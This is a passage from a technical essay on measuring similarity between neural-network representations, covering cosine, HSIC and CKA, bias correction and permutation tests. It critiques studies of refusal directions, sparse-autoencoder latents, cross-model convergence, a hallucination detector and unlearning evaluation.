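Adding αv to an activation changes its dot product with u by α(u · v). If u and v are orthogonal, the dot product stays the same whether we add αv or remove v by subtracting the activation's projection onto it. This is guaranteed only at the layer where we make the change, because later layers can change the component along u based on the component along v.

Statistical independence doesn't rule out one reading affecting another either. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin flips, each 1 or -1, and a later layer computes c = ab. Then c is independent of a, so their HSIC is 0 with any kernel, but changing the sign of a always changes the sign of c. Conversely, two readings may be strongly dependent because both are high on French text, even though removing one doesn't affect the other.

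A study of how chat models refuse requests shows that orthogonal directions can still affect each other. Earlier work had subtracted a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones to find a direction that controls whether it refuses. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find a second refusal direction exactly orthogonal to the first. On 128 prompts, they measured the cosine between each direction and the last token's activation at every layer, both normally and with the other direction removed. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

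They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged in every layer considered. They added a penalty on such changes to their search and found a direction in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, that barely interacted with the original one. Repeating the search gave several directions that satisfied the condition with respect to all the earlier ones. Each still influenced refusal, though later ones had less effect, and intervening on several together had more effect than intervening on one. This suggests that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

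The definition is almost impossible to satisfy literally. Removing μ shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with any direction orthogonal to μ. If the activation has a cosine of 0.2 with μ, the increase is about 2%, so in practice the condition has to be approximate. Measuring the change in the dot product instead would avoid this effect of length.

The definition also covers only how strongly each direction appears in the activations. In the coin-flip example, reversing a leaves b unchanged but reverses the effect of b on c, so a and b would pass the test even though they interact completely. Finally, the penalty used only the last token of harmful prompts, so the directions could still affect each other at other tokens or on other prompts.

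### Sparse autoencoders: decoder vectors and activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding directions. An SAE approximates each activation as a weighted sum of learned vectors,

x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + b,

where only a few of the weights h are above zero for any one input. Each weight and its vector together make up a latent. The decoder vector d is fixed after training, while the latent's activation h changes with the input.

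Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three measures of similarity between latents. The first is the cosine between decoder vectors. The second is co-activation,

E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]),

which is the cosine between two latents' activations over all inputs. They prove that neither constrains the other, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Their examples use a nonnegative number z that varies between inputs, and fixed vectors g, g₁ and g₂ of length 1, with g₁ and g₂ orthogonal:

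| Activation | Latents | Decoder cosine | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = zg | Both write along g; one is active when z ≤ 2, the other when z > 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x = z(g₁ + g₂) | One writes along g₁, the other along g₂; both have activation z | 0 | 1 |

Two latents can have a co-activation of 0 and still be dependent. In the first row, exactly one latent is active whenever z is positive, so the two are strongly dependent. Independent latents have a nonzero co-activation because the formula doesn't centre the activations. For example, two latents that are independently active on half of all tokens, with value 1 each time, have a co-activation of 0.5. If each is active on 1% of tokens instead, their co-activation is 0.01, so centring matters mainly for latents that are often active.

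The third measure removes each latent's contribution in turn and compares the resulting changes in the model's output. Decoder cosine can overstate or understate how similar these changes are. Suppose the rest of the network is linear and its output depends only on the second coordinate. The decoder vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, -0.1) have a cosine of 0.98 but change the output in opposite directions. If the output instead depends only on the sum of the coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical effects despite a cosine of 0.

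These constructions show that this can happen, but not how often. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, report some evidence of how often it does in Pythia-160M, another small language model. They looked for sets of three latents. Each set had one latent in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of layer 8's feed-forward step, and a target in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the feed-forward latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

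Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of those, the target's decoder vector had a cosine below 0.7 with both of the other two, and in 62.1% both cosines were below 0.4. Strong effects were still more common when the feed-forward latent and the target had a high cosine. They occurred in 70.2% of triples where that cosine was at least 0.7, compared with about 14% of the rest. In a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, 53.6% of strong triples had both cosines below 0.7, and 18.9% had both below 0.4.

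This is good evidence that a cosine threshold misses many causal links, but weaker evidence that nearly orthogonal latents affect each other. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and even a cosine of 0.4 would be a very large overlap. Most of the strong triples had a moderate cosine between the feed-forward latent and the target, whereas the cosine between the layer 7 latent and the target was usually near zero.

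The choice of vectors may also explain part of the result. Droste and colleagues compared d with the target's decoder vector, but the target's response depends on the dot product of d with its encoder vector, the weights that compute its activation. This is because the feed-forward output adds directly to the residual stream in Pythia, so removing the latent subtracts hd and changes nothing else before the measurement. The response also depends on the values of the other latents, because this type of SAE keeps only the latents with the largest values. A comparison with the encoder vector might have recovered many of the missing links.

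*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, compares decoder vectors with known target directions. An SAE can learn a decoder vector close to the target direction even though the corresponding latent almost never fires, because other latents activate instead. Across two SAEs, the correlation between a latent's cosine similarity to its target and the specificity of the effect of removing that latent was 0.657. Cosine similarity therefore accounts for about 43% of the variance in specificity. It is useful for choosing which latents to test by removal, but it can't replace that test.

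Decoder cosines also depend partly on the data, since training sets the decoder vectors. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studies this in toy models whose true features are known. If the SAE uses too many or too few active latents per input, its decoder vectors mix correlated features, and the cosines between them rise. The average cosine was lowest at the correct number. A high cosine between two latents may therefore mean that their concepts occur together in the training data and the SAE has blended them.

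Both properties are worth measuring, as *Look Before You Steer* (2026) does before using a latent to change a model's behaviour. The paper computes the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder vector and its nearest neighbours, and the average correlation between the latent's activations and those of the latents most often active with it. Unlike co-activation, correlation centres the activations. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel could replace correlation without any other change to the method.

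### HSIC in place of covariance

Some training methods try to make features independent by penalising their covariance. VICReg, for example, learns from unlabelled images by training a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. It keeps each unit's variance from becoming too small, so that the network doesn't give every image the same vector, and it penalises covariance between units. Units with zero covariance can still depend on each other nonlinearly.

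*Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade et al., 2026) replaces that penalty with one that compares the whole distribution of features with a target distribution, in which units are independent and many values are exactly zero. The method projects the network's features and random samples from the target onto the same random directions, sorts both sets of projections, and penalises the differences between them.

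They then used normalised HSIC to measure the remaining dependence between pairs of units. Their method left less dependence than VICReg or a nonnegative version of VICReg, as one would expect if penalising covariance leaves other kinds of dependence in place. The training did not use HSIC, so the lower score was not simply the result of optimising the measure used in the test.

The benefit for image recognition is less clear. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a linear classifier on the encoder's output reached 85.1% accuracy with the best settings of the new method, compared with 84.2% for VICReg and 84.5% for the nonnegative version. SimCLR, which trains by contrasting different images, also had low normalised HSIC but reached only 83.4%, so lower dependence between units does not guarantee a more accurate classifier.

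In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) use HSIC during training. They consider two properties of the data, A and B, where A normally determines B. A network trained to recognise A can then predict it by detecting B instead. In interventional data, B is set at random, so A and B are independent. The features for A and B should be independent on those examples too.

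The first test uses points in the plane arranged like the blades of a windmill. A determines the blade, and B determines the distance from the centre. Of 40,000 training points, 1% were interventional. A standard network recognised A in 99.97% of ordinary cases but 58.56% of interventional ones, little better than guessing. Normalised HSIC between its features for A and for B on interventional data was 0.786. Giving the interventional points more weight in training reduced this to 0.537 and raised interventional accuracy to 68.65%.

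They then trained many networks of different sizes. The rank correlation between normalised HSIC and the relative loss of accuracy was 0.81. Every network that lost a lot of accuracy also had high dependence, but some networks with high dependence lost little. This is plausible because the features for A can contain information about B that the final classifier ignores.

Their method, RepLIn, penalises normalised HSIC between the two sets of features, using interventional examples only. On its own, this penalty would reward features that contain no information at all, so a second term rewards dependence between each set of features and its own label. The table gives the accuracy for A on interventional data. Both standard training and RepLIn give extra weight to interventional points here:

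| Interventional share of training data | Standard training | Best of six other methods | RepLIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.7% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 71.0% | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 78.4% |

The method also helped with photographs of faces sampled so that smiling and gender were related. The relative loss of accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than with standard training. In a harder artificial problem with five related properties, accuracy for one of them rose from 79.7% to 95.4% when half the data was interventional, but there was no gain when the share was 10% or less.

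These results support penalising dependence on interventional data, but they don't show that the penalty has to be nonlinear. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that a penalty on squared covariances, which is linear HSIC, is enough to give a robust model when the data and the network are both linear and there is enough interventional data. The table doesn't include a covariance penalty on the windmill data, so the contribution of the Gaussian kernel there is unknown.

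The features for A and B come from separate encoders with no shared axes, so an orthogonality penalty would not have been a natural alternative.

### What a low cosine supports

A low cosine does support a claim about interference within one layer. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) analyse a model in which each activation is a sum of feature vectors of length 1 and the network reads each feature with a dot product. Increasing one feature by δ shifts the reading of another by δ times the cosine between their vectors. They prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the model's output. The part of the bound due to this increase is proportional to δ² times the sum of a feature's squared cosines with all the others, averaged over features.

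This sum can't be zero when there are more features than dimensions. Their SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound, a classical result they cite, implies that the sum averages at least 27. If the overlap were spread evenly, every pair would have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the effect on any one reading would be small. But a network that combines thousands of readings could still respond to the total.

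Researchers tested whether reducing the overlap between the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes interventions on its latents more reliable. They fine-tuned four versions of the SAE with different penalties on the cosines between these vectors, then fine-tuned the language model around each. In 3,960 trials on maths problems, they switched off the latent for one first name and switched on the latent for another. The model used the new name 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one. Its accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

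The evidence that other features stayed undisturbed is less convincing. One measure, how much of the original answer survived the change of name, was 0.763 without the penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and 0.773 with the strongest. Each setting had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. Correct arithmetic is also a weak test of isolation, because a person's name doesn't affect the answer.

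The theory also assumes that nothing nonlinear happens between the intervention and the readings. The refusal directions of Wollschläger and colleagues were exactly orthogonal and still affected each other in later layers. Different claims about a pair of features therefore need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Adding one vector barely changes the reading along the other in the same layer | Cosine near 0 |
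| The readings have no linear relationship | Correlation or linear HSIC near 0 |
| One reading carries no information about the other | HSIC near 0 with a characteristic kernel, such as the Gaussian |
| Changing one feature leaves the other unchanged in later layers | Intervention, measuring the other feature |
| Changing one feature leaves the other's effect on the output unchanged | Interventions on each feature separately and on both together |

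Correlation and HSIC values also hold only for the data used to compute them. Two features that are independent in news articles may be strongly dependent in code, even though the cosine between their directions is the same in both.

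## Estimating HSIC and CKA from limited samples

A cosine can be computed from two vectors, but HSIC needs several examples because it measures whether two layers vary together. With one example, centring leaves only zeros. With two, every centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the same matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and -1 elsewhere, so CKA between any two layers is 1, provided each layer gives the two examples different vectors.

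The examples also have to be correctly paired. For the film reviews, layers X and Y have a linear CKA of 1. If we mislabel the rows of Y by swapping "awful" with "weak" and "good" with "superb", CKA only falls to 0.80. Pairing these four reviews at random gives an average CKA of 0.66 over all 24 possible orderings of the rows.

### Biased and unbiased estimators

The usual estimate of HSIC, tr(KHLH)/(n - 1)², tends to be too high in small samples because it includes the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices. These entries compare each example with itself, so they are large in both layers however we pair the examples.

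Song and colleagues derived an estimator without this bias. Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of n ones. Then

HSICᵤ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n - 1)(n - 2)) - 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n - 2)] / (n(n - 3)).

The estimator's three terms correspond to those of the population formula. It requires at least four examples and can be negative. Using it for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which ranges from -1 to 1. Debiased CKA removes the large upward bias, though it is not exactly unbiased because it is a ratio of unbiased estimates.

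For the film reviews, debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over the 24 orderings. However, it is still 1 for the mislabelled pairing above, because four examples give too few independent numbers to distinguish that pairing from the correct one. Debiasing corrects the average score, but a single score from a small sample can still be far off.

Given the Gram matrices, both estimators take time and memory proportional to n². With 10,000 examples, each matrix has 100 million entries and takes up 800 megabytes at double precision. Computing the matrices takes about n²p operations for a layer of p units. Multiplying out KHLH would take n³ operations, but centring each matrix and summing the products of matching entries avoids this.

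### Chance similarity in wide layers

How high is biased CKA when two layers have nothing to do with each other? Suppose each layer has p units and every activation is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. After centring, the expected values are

- ‖YᵀX‖²: (n - 1)p²
- ‖XᵀX‖² and ‖YᵀY‖²: (n - 1)p(n + p)

Their square roots multiply to ‖XᵀX‖‖YᵀY‖ in the denominator of linear CKA, so

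CKA by chance ≈ p / (n + p).

For a width of 4,096, which is common in language models with about 7 billion parameters, this gives:

| Examples | Linear CKA of two unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 0.804 |
| 4,096 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.291 |
| 100,000 | 0.039 |

This happens because random vectors in a space with many more dimensions than examples are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths. Both Gram matrices are then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes them similar to each other. Getting the chance level below 0.05 takes 19 times as many examples as units, or about 78,000 here.

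Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal components, the same calculation gives D/(n + D), where

D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

is the layer's effective number of dimensions. When all the variances are equal, D is p. A layer with 4,096 units but a D of 50 would have a chance level of about 0.05 on 1,000 examples, not 0.80. For two layers with different values of D, the chance level is the geometric mean of their separate levels. The table is therefore a guide to the worst case, and the actual chance level has to come from the data.

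Brain recordings are especially vulnerable to this bias because scanning is expensive, which limits the number of samples, and each scan gives many measurements. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, first compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. By the formula above, biased CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. They found that biased CKA did rise with the number of columns, while debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity.

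They then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same images. The functional MRI recordings covered 720 images and three people. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure magnetic fields outside the head, covered 1,854 images and three people. Each comparison had two controls, one that shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images and one that replaced them with random numbers.

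Biased CKA was high even for random numbers. It increased through the layers of both classifiers with both the real and the shuffled recordings. Without the shuffled control, this increase could easily have been mistaken for a response to the images. Biased CKA was slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one with MRI, and no higher with MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for random numbers and shuffled recordings, slightly positive for the real MRI recordings, and zero for the real MEG recordings.

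Murphy and colleagues suggest that biased CKA is also sensitive to the general structure of brain recordings. The effective number of dimensions would explain this, since it sets the chance level and is unaffected by shuffling.

### Permutation tests

Shuffling also provides a significance test that works for any similarity measure. We compute the score with the correct pairing, then shuffle the rows of one layer K times and recompute the score each time. If b of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the score for the correct pairing, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1). We don't need to recompute any kernel values, because shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of one Gram matrix.

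The four film reviews can establish little, even though the two layers arrange them identically. Of the 24 possible orderings of the reviews, both the correct one and its exact reversal give a CKA of 1, so the p-value is 2/24, or 0.083.

For the average score over all shuffles, there is an exact formula. If K꜀ and L꜀ are the centred Gram matrices, average biased CKA is

tr(K꜀) tr(L꜀) / ((n - 1) ‖K꜀‖ ‖L꜀‖).

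For the reviews, this is 19 × 19 / (3 × 181), which gives the 0.66 above. It takes almost no extra work to report beside a CKA score, and it doesn't require normally distributed activations.

Shuffling is valid only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that any order would be equally likely if the layers were unrelated. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not exchangeable, because they share a topic and a context. Shuffling tokens individually destroys similarities between neighbours that two unrelated layers might both have, so the test can produce too many false positives. One remedy is to shuffle whole texts instead.

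### Bandwidth and sample size

A Gaussian kernel also requires a bandwidth σ, and the choice can decide the result. Researchers commonly set σ to the median distance between examples, which gives a typical pair a kernel value of exp(-½), or 0.61. Another rule sets σ to √p. If the p units are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, a typical distance is √(2p) and a typical pair has a kernel value of exp(-1), or 0.37. If the activations are much larger or smaller than this, the second rule can put the kernel values for all pairs near 0 or near 1, respectively.

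Gaussian CKA can be high by chance even when the median rule sets the bandwidth. In high dimensions, the distances between random examples are nearly equal, so the off-diagonal kernel values are all close to some constant c. Centring turns this Gram matrix into approximately (1 - c)H, which is the same for every layer apart from its scale. Gaussian CKA is then close to 1, just like linear CKA, and needs the same correction.

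If someone tries several bandwidths and reports the one with the highest score, the permutation test has to repeat that search for each shuffle. Otherwise it compares the best of several scores on the real data with a single score from each shuffle.

### Re-testing the Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and the other text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rose with model size, but larger models also have wider layers, which raise biased CKA even between unrelated representations.

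Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify another source of inflated similarity scores. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Comparing two 32-layer models gives 1,024 chances to find a high score, while comparing two 12-layer models gives 144. Deeper models can therefore look more similar even if none of their layers are related.

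Their correction applies to both problems:

1. Compute the reported statistic, such as the maximum over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the examples of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and compute the same statistic again. Repeat this, for example 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ, the 95th percentile of the real and shuffled scores together.
4. Report (s - τ)/(1 - τ), where s is the real score, or 0 if s is below τ.

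With a threshold of 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes a calibrated score of 0.5, and a perfect score stays at 1. In tests on independent random data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero regardless of width or depth. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation.

They repeated the original comparison on 1,024 images with captions, using 204 pairs of vision and language models. The ratio of width to number of examples ranged from 0.19 to 8. For two layers of equal width with random normal activations, p/(n + p) would be 0.16 at the lower end and 0.89 at the upper. The table shows how strongly each measure's score correlated with the language model's capability:

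| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one layer to fit the other as closely as possible. Mutual nearest neighbours is the share of an example's 10 nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among its 10 nearest in the other. The share expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width of the layers.

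Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker because a correlation of 0.45 is not zero. They also report that Gaussian CKA with a small bandwidth shows no alignment after calibration, and infer that models don't agree on the distances between neighbours. Whether this inference holds depends on how small the bandwidth is. At a very small bandwidth, the score hardly depends on how the layers are related, so shuffling the examples barely changes it even if the layers are similar.

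CKA covers all pairs of examples and depends on their distances, while mutual nearest neighbours covers only close pairs and ignores how close they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. Its global measure links all the examples of a layer into a minimum spanning tree, the single network with the smallest possible total length, and counts the links that two layers share. It uses the same calibration as the earlier study. The overlap still rose with model capability in both image-text and video-text comparisons.

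They then weighted each shared neighbour or link by how closely the two layers agree on its length. As they required closer agreement, the scores fell and the trend flattened for both measures. This suggests that CKA lost its trend because it depends on distances, not because it covers the whole dataset.

The test has two weaknesses. First, a minimum spanning tree captures less global structure than its name suggests. It always includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours and the two measures overlap heavily. Second, the stricter settings are extreme. If a distance differs by 10% between two layers, the link keeps 91% of its weight at the most tolerant setting but less than 0.01% at the middle one. Hardly any two networks would match that closely, so the flat trends at the strict settings are little evidence about convergence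 in a looser sense.

### Near-perfect CKA on a few shared tokens

The chance level also matters for the CKA of 0.9997 that Mitra and Kumar report for Mistral-7B on parallel sentences. They describe it as nearly complete convergence between languages, but they accepted sentence pairs with as few as three shared tokens.

Mistral-7B has 4,096 units per layer. If its activations varied equally in all directions, two unrelated layers would have a biased CKA of 0.9993 on three tokens and 0.995 on 20. The printed CKA formula is the biased one, so it does not correct for this. Debiased CKA would be undefined for sentences with only three tokens in common.

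Chance may not fully explain scores this high, because real activations have fewer effective dimensions and therefore a lower chance level. The first token's very large activation could also produce them. If the marker that opens every text counts as a shared token, one row of each activation matrix is far larger than the others. The difference between that row and the rest then determines almost all of both centred Gram matrices, so CKA is close to 1 regardless of the other tokens' activations.

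A permutation test alone would not expose this problem. Most shuffles would separate the two large rows and lower the score sharply, so the result could be significant merely because both texts begin with the same marker. A convincing version of the experiment would leave out the first token, use many more shared tokens, and report debiased CKA alongside the score for shuffled tokens.

The averages for code models varied widely, from 0.52 for the Python version of CodeLlama-7B to 0.997 for CodeLlama-13B. Differences in the number of shared tokens can't easily explain this, because the models were given the same programs and have similar tokenisers. But without a chance level for each model, we can't tell how much of the variation reflects similarity between programming languages.

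### HIDE: an HSIC-like score without natural pairs

*HIDE and Seek* (2025) proposes a way to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported by the prompt. The idea is that a model's representation of a sound answer depends statistically on its representation of the prompt, and that this dependence weakens when the model hallucinates. The method, HIDE, works as follows:

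1. The language model answers the prompt once, and HIDE records the activations of a middle layer.
2. A keyword extractor called KeyBERT ranks the words of the prompt and of the answer separately.
3. HIDE takes the top n tokens from each list, where n is 20 or the length of the shorter text, whichever is smaller.
4. It computes an HSIC-like score between the two sets of activations with a Gaussian kernel. A score below a threshold counts as a hallucination.

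The tests covered six Llama and Gemma models and four sets of questions. The main measure was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucination, so 50% is chance. HIDE's AUC-ROC was on average 29% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best other method that needs only one answer. It was also about 3% higher than that of the best method that generates several answers, and HIDE took about half as long as that method.

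The 29% is partly due to the poor scores of the other single-answer methods. These were perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model found its own answer, and an energy score computed from the model's raw outputs. For Llama-3-8B, with exact match to the reference as the criterion, perplexity averaged 46.8%, energy 36.9% and HIDE 72.2%. A method that scores well below 50% is informative if we reverse its predictions. On TriviaQA, one of the question sets, energy scored 27.3% with this model, so reversing it would have given 72.7%, higher than HIDE's 64.4%.

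A more basic problem is that HSIC requires paired observations, but KeyBERT ranks each text's keywords separately, so the fifth keyword of the prompt has no connection to the fifth keyword of the answer. In one published example, the score pairs "rivalry" with "Angeles" and "southern" with "California". Even if the answer depended closely on the prompt, there is no reason to expect this pairing to show it.

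The formula suggests what the score measures instead. The unbiased estimator is undefined for fewer than four tokens, so HIDE replaces each factor such as n - 1 or n - 3 with n:

HIDE score = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/n² - (2/n) 1ᵀK̃L̃1] / n².

Suppose the bandwidth is so large that all kernel values are close to 1. The Gram matrices then contain no information about the activations, and the unbiased estimator is exactly 0. In the HIDE score, the three terms in the brackets become n(n - 1), (n - 1)² and -2(n - 1)², which add up to n - 1. The score is therefore

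(n - 1) / n²,

which depends only on the number of tokens. It is 0.25 for n = 2, 0.122 for n = 7 and 0.0475 for n = 20.

The paper prints the selected tokens and the score for six answers by Llama-3-8B, so we can check this formula directly:

| Answer | Tokens selected | (n - 1)/n² | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Ledger | 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| The Nikkei | 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| The University of California, Los Angeles | 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
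| A sentence naming Jonathan Gilbert as an actor | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Ross Bagdasarian, Sr. | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| A sentence about people who are not citizens | 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

All six scores match to within 0.001. In these examples the activations contribute almost nothing.

Other results in the paper fit the same explanation. The published scores range from 0 to 0.25, as does (n - 1)/n². The recommended threshold of 0.12 lies between the values for seven and eight tokens, so it amounts to a rule that an answer with eight or more selected tokens is a hallucination. An answer with a single token scores 0 and is also classed as a hallucination, even if it is correct. The paper acknowledges this failure and gives "Greece" as an example.

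With the ordinary biased estimator, the highest score was 2.74 × 10⁻¹¹. Centring removes any constant from the Gram matrices, so we would expect a value this small if the kernel values were nearly equal. If they had been close to 0, the biased estimate would have been about 1/(n - 1).

The paper varies several parts of the method and takes the stable results as a sign of robustness. If the score mostly counts tokens, stability is unsurprising:

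- **Bandwidth.** The kernel is exp(-γ‖x - x′‖²), and performance was stable for γ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. In terms of σ, this is a range from about 22,000 down to 22. Performance fell sharply at γ = 0.1 and above, where σ is at most 2.2 and the kernel values would start to approach 0.
- **Kernel.** Eight of nine kernels gave similar results, with the polynomial kernel much worse. Any kernel with roughly equal values for all pairs of tokens gives a multiple of (n - 1)/n².
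- **Layer.** Performance hardly changed across all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 of Gemma-2-9B, although the number of tokens is the only thing that is certain to be the same in every layer.
- **Token limit.** Raising the limit from 5 to 10 tokens helped, while raising it beyond 15 to 20 made little difference. With a limit of 5, all answers of five or more tokens would get the same score.
- **Choice of tokens.** Replacing the keywords with the main directions of variation in each text gave almost identical results.

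The biased estimator is a proper estimate of HSIC, yet it was worse at detecting hallucinations than the modified formula. The paper attributes this to the estimator's tiny values, which make it hard to set a threshold. But AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, so their size shouldn't matter unless rounding errors change that order. This could happen at 10⁻¹¹, so a fair comparison would also use a smaller bandwidth.

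The paper proves that its score approaches HSIC as n grows. This holds even if the score mostly reflects the number of tokens, because the term (n - 1)/n² shrinks to 0. But n is at most 20 in the standard set-up, and at that size this term makes up nearly the whole score.

Counting tokens could still detect hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested answer length on its own as a detector, using a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Across three question sets, length had an AUC-ROC of 64 to 69% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 66 to 73% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. These figures are not directly comparable with HIDE's because the models, prompts and criteria differ.

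HIDE's criteria for a correct answer probably favour length even more. They are exact match, similarity between sentence embeddings, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference. A long answer can be correct and still fail all three. In *The Illusion of Progress*, ROUGE labels agreed with human judgement only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.14, compared with 0.72 for the language-model judge). In one of HIDE's own examples, the reference answer to a question about the Chipmunks is David Seville. The model named Ross Bagdasarian, which is right because David Seville was his stage name, but doesn't match the reference. HIDE gave the answer a low score because the generated text continued beyond the name.

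HIDE's evaluation lacks a comparison with a detector that uses only token count, on the same answers and with the same criteria. If (n - 1)/n² gives the same AUC-ROC as HIDE, the activations add nothing. *The First Token Knows* (2026) includes a similar control for a detector that uses the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. On the TriviaQA questions, this confidence had a correlation of -0.11 to -0.25 with answer length, and of -0.05 to -0.18 among answers of equal correctness, so length explained little of that detector's score.

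### HSIC between two random halves

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) also uses HSIC without natural pairs. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain training examples from a trained model, for instance after a privacy request. To test whether the model still treats a set of images as training data, Split-half Dependence Evaluation (SDE), the paper's method, randomly splits the set in half and computes HSIC between the two halves' activations. The reasoning is that training on the images together makes the model's responses to them depend on each other.

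Images in the two halves are paired arbitrarily. SDE shuffles one half 200 times and keeps all 200 HSIC values. It then compares their distribution with the distributions for images known to be in the training data and images known to be outside it. SDE therefore uses the shuffled values as its measurement, whereas an ordinary permutation test uses them to estimate what HSIC would be if there were no relationship.

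The values can still differ between sets of images. With a Gaussian kernel, the average of HSIC over all shuffles is approximately

(1 - k̄)(1 - l̄) / n,

where n is the number of images in each half, and k̄ and l̄ are the average kernel values within each half. It is larger when the activations within each half are more spread out. SDE therefore seems to measure spread and not dependence. This could still reveal training data, because a network that has overfitted may push its training images further apart by class than it does new images.

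The study's theoretical argument doesn't support the original interpretation. It splits the covariance between the halves into four terms and removes three of them because the two images come from independent draws. The same reasoning would also remove the fourth term, on which the conclusion depends.

SDE worked well on some networks. The test used networks that had not been trained on the images, so the right answer was known. On sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training data left out, SDE had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.95 for ResNet-18 and 0.66 for a simpler network. For ResNet-18, two measures of the distance between distributions, MMD and Wasserstein distance, scored 0.70 and 0.89.

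SDE and a standard privacy test also gave different results for an unlearning method called Unroll. The standard test, which predicts which images were in the training data, had the same success rate, 0.30, for Unroll as for a network retrained without the images. SDE classified only 3% of the sets that Unroll was supposed to have forgotten as outside the training data, compared with 87% for the retrained network. Unroll's accuracy on those images was 99.2%, against 93.3% for the retrained network, which supports the SDE result.

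A simple control would compare the average kernel values without computing HSIC. If these averages separate training images from new ones as well as HSIC does, the split into halves is unnecessary. The study's very small p-values, such as 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the difference between training and new images, mainly show that two particular sets of images differ, because they were calculated as if 200 shuffles of the same images were 200 independent observations. The F1 scores are better evidence because they come from repeating the test on many separately drawn sets.

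## What each measure misses: dominant directions and model behaviour

A large sample rules out chance similarity, but two representations can still score high and differ in ways that affect the model's output. CKA and cosine similarity both give most weight to the largest components of the activations, and the output can depend on small ones.

Suppose a layer has two units and belongs to a model that sometimes refuses requests. Unit 1 is 10 for English requests and -10 for French ones. Unit 2 is 1 or -1, and the model refuses when it is positive. Layer Y comes from a retrained copy of the model, in which unit 2 has changed for French requests only:

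| Request | X | Y | Cosine | Refusal with X | Refusal with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | 1 | yes | yes |
| English, harmless | (10, -1) | (10, -1) | 1 | no | no |
| French, harmful | (-10, 1) | (-10, -1) | 0.98 | yes | no |
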